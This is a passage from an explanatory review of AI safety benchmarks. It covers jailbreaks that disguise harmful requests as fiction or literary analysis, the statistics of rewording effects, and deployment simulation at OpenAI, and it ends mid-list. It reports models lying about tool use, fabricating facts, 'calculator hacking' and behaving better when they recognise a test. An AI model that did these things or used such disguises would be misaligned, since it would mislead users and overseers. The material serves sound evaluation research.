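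The procedure also worked on StrongREJECT, which was used to test it beyond the two datasets that inspired it. But StrongREJECT includes only prompts that leading models refused, so its failure rate was low in the original wording, and almost any rewording could be expected to raise it somewhat. The rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%, which is far more than the several percentage points that this kind of selection might plausibly explain.

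It is harder to tell which change caused the rise, because the rewrites remove alarming words and add a fictional setting at the same time, and Golchin and Wetter do not report the effect of each separately. They conclude that triggering cues largely drive refusals, but the results fit equally well with models allowing more in fiction, or failing to connect an invented scene with a real harm. The 8 to 23 points that Zhang and colleagues found from replacing one word and the 43 points that Karne found from indirect wording are both well below the 69 to 85 points here. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and scoring, but it suggests that the fictional setting contributes a good deal.

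Golchin and Wetter then let the rewriting model try again whenever a rewrite failed, with all earlier failures as feedback. After two to four further attempts, depending on the benchmark, every model's attack success rate was between 90% and 100%. Those rates measure how often an attacker succeeds when they can keep retrying and discard failures, and they are weak evidence about whether the original scores were inflated.

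The study can show how poorly a low benchmark score predicts resistance to a simple disguise. It provides much less evidence about ordinary users, who have no reason to set a request in an imaginary world. Golchin asks for benchmarks that rely less on stock cues and more closely resemble realistic misuse. It is unclear whether the fictional rewrites meet that standard, because the study did not compare them with requests from actual attackers.

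Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells training and evaluation data to AI developers and so stands to gain if developers decide that the free public benchmarks are inadequate. An independent replication would therefore be useful, and should be feasible because the paper includes all its instructions and settings. It would also help to use a different model as the judge, because GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the responses.

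### Literary and scholarly disguises

The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark, published in April 2026, is the furthest of the three from what a user would naturally write. Galisai and colleagues took harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had the language model DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite them in five styles borrowed from literature, philosophy and related fields. The benchmark has 7,047 items, each a single message not tailored to the model receiving it. DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 voted on whether each response was unsafe. All three were also tested, so each helped to judge its own responses.

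The benchmark grew out of *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), in which the same group found that putting harmful requests into verse sharply raised attack success rates. The group also warned there that benchmark results alone may overstate how robust models are in the real world. The group, Icaro Lab, is a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DEXAI, which MLex describes as an AI safety evaluation company, so it too has a commercial interest in the subject. Inspect Evals' *AHB* page, part of a UK government catalogue of evaluations, lists the benchmark as an external test.

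Across 31 models, the attack success rate was 3.84% for the original prompts and ranged from 36.8% to about 65% for the five styles used to disguise them.

The paper by Galisai and colleagues contains small inconsistencies, none of which affects the main finding. It gives the combined rate for the rewrites as both 55.75% and 55.14%, the gap from the originals as both 51.9 and 51.3 points, and the rate for the highest style as both 65.0% and 64.68%. The individual rates in the results table average 55.75%, so the higher combined figure probably gives every model equal weight while the lower one pools all the responses. The two gaps follow from these figures by subtraction. The paper also lists GPT-5.4 Nano but gives no results for it, and gives results for MiniMax M2.7, which it doesn't list.

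The differences between developers are much larger. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate on the rewrites, 16.73%, followed by MiniMax at 29.24%. OpenAI and Qwen were around 42%, and several developers were above 65%. Individual models ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Rates also differed within OpenAI, with 22.5% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 59.5% for the open model GPT-OSS 20B.

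These differences were almost invisible on the original prompts. Subtracting each developer's reported gap from its failure rate on the rewrites gives approximate rates on the originals of 2.7% for Anthropic, 1.6% for Moonshot AI and 0.3% for MiniMax. Those rates would have given a buyer no reason to prefer Anthropic's models to Moonshot's, but on the rewrites Moonshot's model failed 74.1% of the time, more than four times as often as Anthropic's. This supports the view more strongly than the overall average does, because it shows that scores in the original wording can hide large differences between models as well as make all of them look safer.

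But the same results are evidence against the idea that all refusals depend on familiar wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded safely to more than 90% of requests in styles that look nothing like a standard benchmark prompt. Galisai and colleagues want models to refuse because they understand the user's aim, and some models may be closer to that than others. GLM 5.1, the only model that Golchin and Wetter also tested, appears vulnerable to both kinds of disguise, with a rate of 72.3% here and between 70.5% and 86.96% on their fictional rewrites.

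The high failure rates could come from the demanding analytical task in each rewrite rather than from missing vocabulary. The researchers chose these tasks partly because they would compete with the model's reasons for refusing, so a model might notice the harm and still carry on with the analysis. Anthropic's models may have had low failure rates because they recognised the harmful aim, or because they had learned that strange, elaborate prompts are often jailbreaks. The results can't distinguish these possibilities because every item in the benchmark is harmful. Testing harmless requests in the same five styles would help, since a model that refused those as well would be reacting to the style.

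## The view that wording is a source of measurement error

Deliberate disguises like Golchin and Wetter's fictional scenes sharply raised failure rates on every model they tested. An ordinary change of wording, such as a paraphrase or a translation, might have a smaller effect, making a model fail on some requests and recover on others. If so, a benchmark score, like one reading from an imprecise instrument, could be roughly right on average and still be wrong about many individual requests.

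Zhou and colleagues view wording as a source of measurement error. If models instead reacted mainly to alarming vocabulary, a benchmark's openly harmful sentences should draw fewer unsafe responses than most other versions of the same requests. If wording is mostly a source of error, the original sentences should not consistently draw fewer unsafe responses.

### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues took 370 seed prompts from HarmBench and AdvBench, covering physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing. They used five versions of each: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. They made the paraphrases by running each sentence through Google Translate into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back. Unlike translation software, a language model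 might refuse to reword the worst requests and so remove them from the test. Only the indirect questions came from a language model, DeepSeek-V3.

The same 1,850 prompts went to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all now old. A Claude model judged whether each reply contained practically useful harmful content. A person also labelled 185 of the replies, and the judge's agreement with those labels was 0.86, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was nearly as good on Chinese replies (0.82), so the judge probably didn't create differences between wordings by misreading one language.

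Zhou and colleagues then made 20 comparisons, testing each rewording against the original separately for each model. They used McNemar's test, a paired test that counts only the requests whose result changed. If the rewording made no difference overall, these requests should split about evenly between new failures and recoveries. When GPT-4o-mini received the requests in Chinese, 24 results changed from safe to unsafe and 2 from unsafe to safe. If both kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 95,000 tries. The net change of 22 requests raised the unsafe rate by 5.9 percentage points.

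Running 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm even if rewording had no effect. Zhou and colleagues therefore applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. Only 6 of the 20 comparisons remained significant. Five were decreases in unsafe responses, and the only increase was for GPT-4o-mini in Chinese.

The tests in the 14 other comparisons had little power, so they don't rule out an effect of rewording. In a typical comparison only 26 requests changed result, and in one only 6 did. With 26 changes, a split of 19 to 7 would pass a single test at the 5% threshold, but the strictest step of Holm's correction requires 21 to 5. A real shift of 3 or 4 points could easily have been missed.

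The table gives the unsafe rates. The third column is calculated from the rates that Zhou and colleagues report for each rewording:

| Model | Original wording | Average of four rewordings | Worst single wording | Unsafe in at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.6% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
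| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 9.0% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 14.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

The phrasing gap for the four rewordings therefore runs from about −6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to about +1.5 for GPT-4o-mini. For three of the five models, the benchmark's own wording made the model look less safe than the rewordings did, so canonical prompts do not always make a model look safer. The signs stay the same without the indirect questions, some of which had softened the request. The paper's title says that single canonical prompts "underestimate" sensitivity to wording, which refers to the last column of the table rather than to the phrasing gap.

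Part of the fall in unsafe responses may come from how the experiment measured them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the original requests and only 58.6% of the Chinese ones, yet its unsafe rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%. Zhou and colleagues limited replies to 256 tokens, so some may have been cut off before they reached anything useful to a wrongdoer.

Karne found that indirect wording raised Gemma 4 31B's compliance by 43 points, while Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. These rates aren't directly comparable, because Karne counted any compliance and Zhou and colleagues counted only useful harmful content. Indirect wording did lower the refusal rates of four of Zhou and colleagues' five models, by 3 to 10 points. That is still much less than the change Karne found, and the two experiments differ in too many ways to identify the reason.

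### Counting a failure in any wording

The last column of the table gives the share of seeds for which at least one of the five wordings drew an unsafe response. This share exceeded the rate for the worst single wording by 3.3 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the other models in between. Between 5.4% and 13.0% of all seeds were safe in the original wording but unsafe in another. Of the seeds that were safe in the original wording, about 6% to 15% were unsafe in another.

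Rewording therefore changed many individual results even where it barely changed the average. The clearest case is GPT-4o, whose unsafe rate stayed between 4.3% and 7.0% in every wording. Because different requests failed each time, 12.4% of the seed requests failed at least once.

A higher union of failures across wordings does not necessarily mean a worse model, because adding wordings can only raise the union or leave it unchanged, just as extra tries do for an attack success rate. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of producing a failure, the same model has a union of 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, with five wordings and 88% with 20.

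The gap between the union and the worst single wording can't be negative, because the union contains every failure in the worst wording, and one extra failure under another wording is enough to make it positive. Zhou and colleagues' finding that the 95% confidence intervals for this gap exclude zero for all five models is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The intervals are more useful as estimates of the gap's size. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval runs from 9.5 to 15.7 points.

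Zhou and colleagues anticipate the objection that a union rises simply because the model gets more chances to fail. They calculate that the unions would be between 26% and 58% if failures in the five wordings were independent. The actual unions were between 12% and 28%, so the same requests must often fail in several wordings.

This calculation doesn't answer the objection, however. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5% of requests always fail, 20% fail at random one time in four whatever the wording, and the rest never fail. Each wording then has an unsafe rate of 10%, and the share of requests that fail under at least one of five wordings is 5% + 20% × (1 − 0.75^5), or about 20%. As in the real data, this is far below the 41% expected under independence, even though wording has no effect in the example. The share is lower only because some requests are riskier than others.

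### Sending the same prompt again

A better check is to repeat the original wording and see whether the results change. Zhou and colleagues sent each original prompt five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0. None of the 370 seeds changed from safe to unsafe on either model, although the text of the replies varied, including in 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats. With no changes in 370 seeds, the true rate of change is probably below 1%.

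For these two models, the check rules out the scenario in the invented example above, in which many requests would have changed label. In the paper's strongest result, 9.2% of seeds on GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% on DeepSeek-V3 failed only after rewording. These figures are too far above zero for random variation in the replies to explain.

It covers only two of the five models, though, and leaves out Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had by far the largest gap between its union and its worst single wording. It also applies only to temperature 0. Zhou and colleagues expect unions to be larger at the higher temperatures of deployed products, because random variation would add failures. Researchers would then have to repeat every wording many times to separate the effect of wording from random variation.

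Repeating a prompt also can't reveal errors that the judge makes consistently. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the models' replies and the judge model fixed while changing the judge's instructions. Across 12 versions, the share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from versions that differed only in phrasing. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found much less sensitivity in a small sample from the AILuminate safety benchmark. The choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score there, while the wording of its instructions by itself accounted for under 0.5%. The effect of the judge's instructions evidently varies a great deal between set-ups. Zhou and colleagues used one set of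 instructions throughout, so their comparison between wordings is fair, but different instructions could have given quite different unions.

They also calculated how many wordings it takes to find most of the failures. One wording chosen at random from the five finds an average of 53% of the seeds in the union, two find 73% and three find 85%. The benchmark's own wording did slightly better than a random choice, finding about 58% on average. They suggest that evaluators plan to use roughly three. Using several is reasonable advice, but the number is specific to this set, since a sixth wording could have added seeds to the union and lowered all of these percentages.

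### Harmless requests and similar rewordings

If rewording makes models unstable in general, it should also affect harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same procedure to XSTest's 250 harmless prompts. Between 6% and 18% of them received an answer in the original wording and a refusal in at least one rewording. These new refusals were more common than new unsafe responses on the harmful seeds for Gemini 2.5 Flash (14.0% against 5.4%) and DeepSeek-V3 (18.0% against 6.2%).

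These figures fit the view that wording disturbs results in both directions. But they are unions across wordings, so they would grow if more wordings were tested, and the repeat-sampling check did not include harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the two sets of prompts cover different topics. Models may be less stable on XSTest's prompts, which use alarming vocabulary, than on everyday messages.

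The choice of rewordings limits both halves of the experiment. Three of the four were made with the same translation software, so they probably share some of its patterns of phrasing. More varied rewordings might have produced larger unions. The indirect questions, the only rewordings made in another way, added new failures on 1.1% to 4.6% of the harmful seeds for the three models with reported figures. No person wrote any of the four rewordings, so the experiment can't show how often models fail on natural phrasing, though it can show that results depend on wording.

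### The fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark made the statistical argument behind this view in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), which criticised how researchers analysed experiments on language. A researcher who wanted to know whether people recognise verbs faster than nouns might show 20 of each to a group of participants. The standard analysis allowed for the possibility that other participants would respond differently, but not that other words would give different results. A difference due to the particular words chosen could therefore be mistaken for a general difference between verbs and nouns.

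Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, summarise Clark's argument that words and sentences have idiosyncrasies, just as people do, and that an analysis has to account for both. Statisticians call the words a fixed effect if the conclusions apply only to those words, and a random effect if the words stand for a larger population. The fallacy is to treat the words as a fixed effect and then draw conclusions about the language.

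Barr and colleagues also give an example with cats. A pet-food maker serves two recipes to seven cats over four weeks and records 56 meals, in which the second recipe appears more popular. The 56 measurements provide good evidence about those seven cats, but much less about cats in general. Similarly, 500 prompts from one author contain many requests but only one person's phrasing.

The resulting errors can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the usual tests reported an effect at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test meant to give a false alarm 5% of the time would give one at least half the time. In some conditions, the corrected tests that Clark proposed reported an effect too rarely. Brain-imaging researchers later had the same argument about the pictures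 and sounds they presented to participants. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* points out that few researchers would trust a comparison of five people with five other people, yet many of them used similarly few stimuli.

Researchers who test language models first noticed the problem in prompt formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts that contained a few worked examples, and Llama 2 13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so a comparison in a single format might favour one of them by accident. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) showed that paraphrasing instructions could also change scores and rankings. They recommend averaging over a large collection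 of prompts to measure a model's robustness, and comparing each model on its own best prompt when choosing one to build a product on.

More recent models still have the problem. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered questions from standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding without changing the correct answers. A single kind of alteration changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. Up to half of the variation in a model's results came from the model answering the same question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another, and the rest came from some questions being harder than others. The first share may include some random variation, because the researchers ran each version only once.

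Romanou and colleagues found that typos and spacing errors reliably lowered accuracy, whereas paraphrases written by GPT-4o had little effect on most models. One explanation they offer is that a language model tidies and standardises a question when it rewords it. If the same is true of safety prompts, tests that use machine-written paraphrases will understate how much results depend on wording.

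Unlike this earlier work, Zhou and colleagues use a union instead of an average. They argue that a safety test has no correct answer to average towards, but one can average an unsafe rate over wordings as well as requests. The choice should depend on the question, as it does for Mizrahi and colleagues. An average estimates how often a model will fail, provided the wordings reflect those of its users. A union is more relevant when the concern is someone who keeps rephrasing a request until the model answers.

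In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the US standards agency NIST (2026) applies a version of Clark's distinction to AI tests, separating a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The second estimate is less certain, and two models may differ clearly on the first but not on the second. NIST's distinction concerns which questions a benchmark includes, but the people who word safety prompts are also a sample.

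### An error that more prompts cannot reduce

The uncertainty from having few writers can be worked out with a simple model. Suppose W writers each put the same I requests in their own words. Let Y be 1 if the response to writer w's version of request i is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, and write it as a sum:

Y = μ + a(i) + b(w) + c(i,w)

Here μ is the unsafe rate across all the requests and writers the evaluator cares about. The term a(i) is how much more or less often than average request i fails, averaged over writers, and b(w) is the same difference for writer w, averaged over requests. The term c(i,w) covers everything else, including the model's reaction to writer w's version of request i and any randomness in the reply. All three terms average zero and are assumed to be unrelated to one another.

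The score is the average of all W × I results. Averaging n independent quantities divides their variance by n. The score contains I request terms, W writer terms and I × W remaining terms, so

Var(score) = σ²(request)/I + σ²(writer)/W + σ²(rest)/(I × W)

where each σ² is the variance of one term. More requests reduce the first and third parts. Only more writers reduce the second. With one writer and an unlimited supply of requests, the variance falls to σ²(writer) and stays there.

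Messing uses a longer formula of the same form for the instructions given to a model, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, derives the equivalent limit for judges. Anand found that one judge, using the scoring instructions of the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, could not reach a standard reliability of 0.8 on that benchmark with any number of questions. The same algebra applies to the people who write safety prompts, though neither paper is about them.

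In an invented example, a model's true unsafe rate is 10%. If each writer could word an unlimited number of requests, the writers' individual rates would have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard deviation is 20 points for requests and 22 for everything else, which together give the right total variance for a result that is unsafe one time in ten. The table compares the standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the score, with the one an evaluator would get by treating every prompt as independent:

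| Writers | Requests | Prompts | Actual standard error | Standard error if prompts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 4.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.0 points | 0.3 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 2.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |

Going from 200 prompts to 10,000 barely improves the estimate if one person writes them all. If the true rate of unsafe responses is 10% but that writer's style draws them on 6% of requests, 10,000 prompts will give an estimate of about 6%, with a reported margin of about half a point either way, far from the true rate. In general, the usual 95% confidence interval becomes more misleading as prompts are added. It would contain the true rate about 64% of the time with 200 prompts, 35% with 1,000 and 12% with 10,000.

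Messing found the same pattern in real data, although the neglected sources of error there were the judge and its instructions. Intervals based on one judge and one set of instructions were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons between chatbots. With 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have been right 95% of the time were right 78% of the time.

The standard error also depends on how an evaluator divides the work among writers. If five writers each word the same 200 requests, they produce 1,000 prompts and the standard error is 2.4 points. If twenty writers each word 50 different requests, they also produce 1,000 prompts, but the standard error is only 1.3 points because there are more writers and more requests. With the second design, however, nobody can compare two wordings of the same request. Running the same prompts again helps least. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models,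 and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated ratings of written English by language models. Five runs of one set-up raised a measure of reliability from 0.74 to only 0.78, while four ratings spread over two models and two versions of the instructions raised it to 0.88.

The figure of 4 points for writers is a guess, and nobody seems to have measured it for safety prompts. Results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that it isn't absurd, since the unsafe rates for their five wordings had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. But translation tools produced those wordings, and human writers might vary more or less. The figure must also shrink as models improve, since wording can't lower a rate of 0.1% by 4 points.

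The formula assumes that the writers are independent, which a team of colleagues usually isn't. If the effects of any two writers have a correlation of ρ, the writer part of the variance becomes

σ²(writer) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/W)

With 20 independent writers, that part contributes an error of 0.9 points in the example. With a correlation of 0.5 between writers, it contributes 2.9 points, and even an unlimited number of writers would leave 2.8. Parmar and colleagues found that people copy the examples in their instructions, so some correlation is likely whenever a team works from one brief. A language model that generates thousands of prompts from a few examples may be little better than one writer.

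If a writer's style raises every model's unsafe rate by the same amount, the differences between models do not change. But a style can affect some models more than others, as Zhou and colleagues found. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate of the five models they tested with the original wording, and the second lowest when the requests were indirect. GPT-4o had the lowest rate in every wording, so some rankings stayed the same. If the model-specific part of a writer's effect had a standard deviation of 3 points, a test with one writer could not reliably distinguish two models less than about 8 points apart, however many prompts it contained.

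Adding writers can reduce the error only if the evaluator draws them from the right population. The calculation treats each writer's habits as random error that tends to cancel out across writers. If benchmark writers as a group state harm more openly than users do, their shared habit is a bias, and averaging over more of them won't remove it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their five wordings are not a sample from any defined population, so their results can't show whether such a bias exists or how large it is. If a model failed on 6% of requests as benchmark writers word them and 10% as users word them, testing with a thousand benchmark writers would still give an estimate very close to 6%.

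## The view that failure rates must come from real conversations

Adding more benchmark writers can't correct a habit they all share, so some researchers would take prompts from users instead. They argue that measuring how often a model misbehaves in use requires a sample of the messages people actually send. With such a sample, evaluators don't have to guess how someone would ask for a forged doctor's note. The sample contains natural phrasing, adversarial rewrites and blunt requests in whatever proportions users produce them. It also includes the earlier turns of each conversation, which single-message benchmarks leave out.

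Unlike R(D), the resulting failure rate depends on how often users make harmful requests, and most messages to a chatbot are harmless. For one kind of harm, and assuming that the model causes it only when someone asks,

violations per message = share of messages that ask × unsafe rate on those messages

If one message in 1,000 asks for help with harassing someone and the model helps in 6% of those cases, there are 6 violations per 100,000 messages. The number is the same if one message in 10,000 asks and the model helps 60% of the time. A model with weak safeguards can therefore have a low violation rate in production traffic. Developers can use that rate to estimate how many violations to expect, but it can't replace the phrasing gap.

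### From standard prompts to hard cases

OpenAI has moved its published tests towards real conversations in stages. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard set of requests for disallowed content. The set was no longer useful for measuring progress, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. In its place the company offered Production Benchmarks, which it had first used with ChatGPT agent. These are conversations drawn from production traffic, in several languages and usually with several turns.

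The GPT-5 card describes the new set both as representative of production data and as deliberately harder than the old one. Those descriptions conflict, because a set of difficult cases doesn't represent ordinary ones. Later cards are worded more carefully. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the conversations represent "challenging examples" from production data, and OpenAI built the set around cases its existing models were not yet handling ideally. OpenAI warns that error rates on the set do not represent average traffic.

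The difference is large. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), published both kinds of rate for GPT-5.4. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

| Kind of violation | Unsafe on Production Benchmarks | Unsafe per 100,000 replies in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
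| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | – |

The rates differ largely because the production rate also counts replies to harmless messages. But the ratio varies so much that no single correction would turn a benchmark score into a production rate. The two measures also rank the harms differently. Sexual content was the most common violation in production, although the model did better on it in the benchmark than on harassment or violence. Non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud, produced no failures in the benchmark but was nearly as common as graphic violence in production.

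Real prompts become unrepresentative when someone selects them for a reason related to the result. Suppose an older model fails on 50 messages in a random sample of 100,000, and its developer turns those 50 into a benchmark. A new model handles 30 of them safely but fails on 40 other messages that the old model handled well. Failures fall from 50 to 20 on the benchmark but rise from 50 to 60 in the full sample, so the benchmark is misleading even though users wrote every prompt. StrongREJECT's filter had the opposite bias, since it kept only prompts that models refused.

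OpenAI's set is less one-sided than this example, since newer models sometimes do worse on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a safe rate for gore of 80.0% for GPT-5.5 and 70.8% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers can also select real prompts by subject. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, tested a new safety training method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, more than half of which concerned illicit wrongdoing. A model sorted the prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use (apparently legitimate but potentially harmful), and the researchers reported results for each category. This works for comparing two training methods on sensitive requests, but an overall failure rate for the 9,000 prompts would depend on how many of each kind the team had collected.

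### Replaying conversations with a new model

A random sample avoids the selection problem, but a developer who wants to know about a model before releasing it has no conversations with that model to sample. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, get around this by replaying conversations that users had with the previous model. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

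1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the judge's instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count the share of replies it flags. That share is the forecast.
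5. After the release, apply the same judge with the same instructions to real conversations with the new model, and compare.

The last step is the biggest departure from an ordinary benchmark, because it can show that the forecast was wrong.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate and help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search, and can occur in reply to an innocent request, so a benchmark of harmful requests would not test for them.

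OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes an early forecast next to the results for hard cases. The forecast was that 99.9534% of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which implies about 47 violations per 100,000. After the release, Williams and colleagues measured 63.4 per 100,000. The forecast was about a quarter too low, though changes in the measurement between the two publications could explain part of the gap.

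### How the forecasts turned out

Williams and colleagues compared simulation with the Production Benchmarks for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a violation would become more or less common. Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the benchmarks in 16. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation was right in 12 and the benchmarks in 7.

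OpenAI emphasises the result for large changes, which matter most for a decision about release. However, a developer can't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so 20 out of 27 is a better guide to how far to trust a new prediction. Three of the benchmarks' six errors on large changes came from the extremism category. No model gave an unsafe response to any extremism prompt in the benchmark, so the benchmark predicted no change each time. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmarks in 7. The benchmark did fail to detect changes in extremism, but that is little evidence about the value of hard cases in the other categories.

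Predicting the rate itself is more difficult. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, all per 100,000 replies, with the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.2, for comparison:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
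| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is impressive because simulation came within 5% of a rate that had more than tripled. But for harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking, assuming no change would have been more accurate than the simulation.

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that simulation would predict rates better than assuming they stayed the same, using a score that penalises forecasts under which the observed counts would be improbable. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where p below 0.05 would have counted as support). It scored better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This pattern is partly to be expected, because an assumption of no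 change is bound to do worse where rates changed more.

Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 20 categories and three releases, but this is a less demanding test. Fabricated facts were far more common than extremism in every model, so copying the old rates would probably have produced a high correlation too.

The team made the forecasts in the table after the release, when it had improved its software but had not looked at the outcomes. The forecasts it registered before the release did not significantly beat either the assumption of unchanged rates (p = 0.64) or estimates from the Production Benchmarks (p = 0.13). In the final analysis, simulation beat the benchmark estimates (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors after seeing the outcomes, and they say readers should not treat the result as confirmatory. However, the corrections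 made both comparisons less favourable to their own method.

### The largest miss

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is a form of cheating in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues found that their automatic search would have discovered it in simulated conversations before that release. This is the best evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can expose a problem nobody had thought to test for. However, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

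To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations that users had already had with it. Because the users' messages were the ones this model had actually received, any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the browser behaved. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old conversations with its simulated replies in new ones, which isolated the effect of changes in what users send. Most of the large errors came from the simulated environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

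This is encouraging for the sampling argument, because messages to one version of ChatGPT were a fair substitute for messages to the next. It also means that a test needs more than realistic prompts to be realistic. The researchers suspect their main problem was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs the product. They say they have since fixed this difference.

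Even rates from real conversations are unstable. Misbehaviour rates often changed more from week to week under a single model than they did when a new model replaced it. Some of the variation came from updates to the instructions OpenAI gives the model, and some presumably from changes in what people were asking. A rate from one fortnight of traffic is therefore weak evidence that one model is safer than another. Replaying the same conversations with both models avoids this problem.

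OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's announcement of the method, puts the median error across all the forecasts at 1.5-fold. For a behaviour that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. For its next models, OpenAI reported better figures on one part of the problem. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour when the company simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its software too much in between, so those forecasts lost their main advantage over a benchmark score, which is that they can be checked.

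The GPT-5.6 card also shows how much the two kinds of test can disagree. On the Production Benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on sexual content and noticeably worse on gore. The simulation predicted that sexual violations would rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The only other significant change it found was a fall in harmful replies about mental health. A reader who saw only the benchmark scores would have worried about gore instead of sexual content.

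### Prompts that models recognise as tests

Artificial prompts may also change the behaviour they are meant to measure, because a model may recognise that the conversation is a test. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, even if the test covers the right harms. Such a model could understand a harmful request in any wording and refuse it because it recognises a test, not because the vocabulary is alarming.

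Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from real use or a test. They had a monitor look for reasoning in which the model said that someone was testing its alignment. And they looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the work. These are some of their results:

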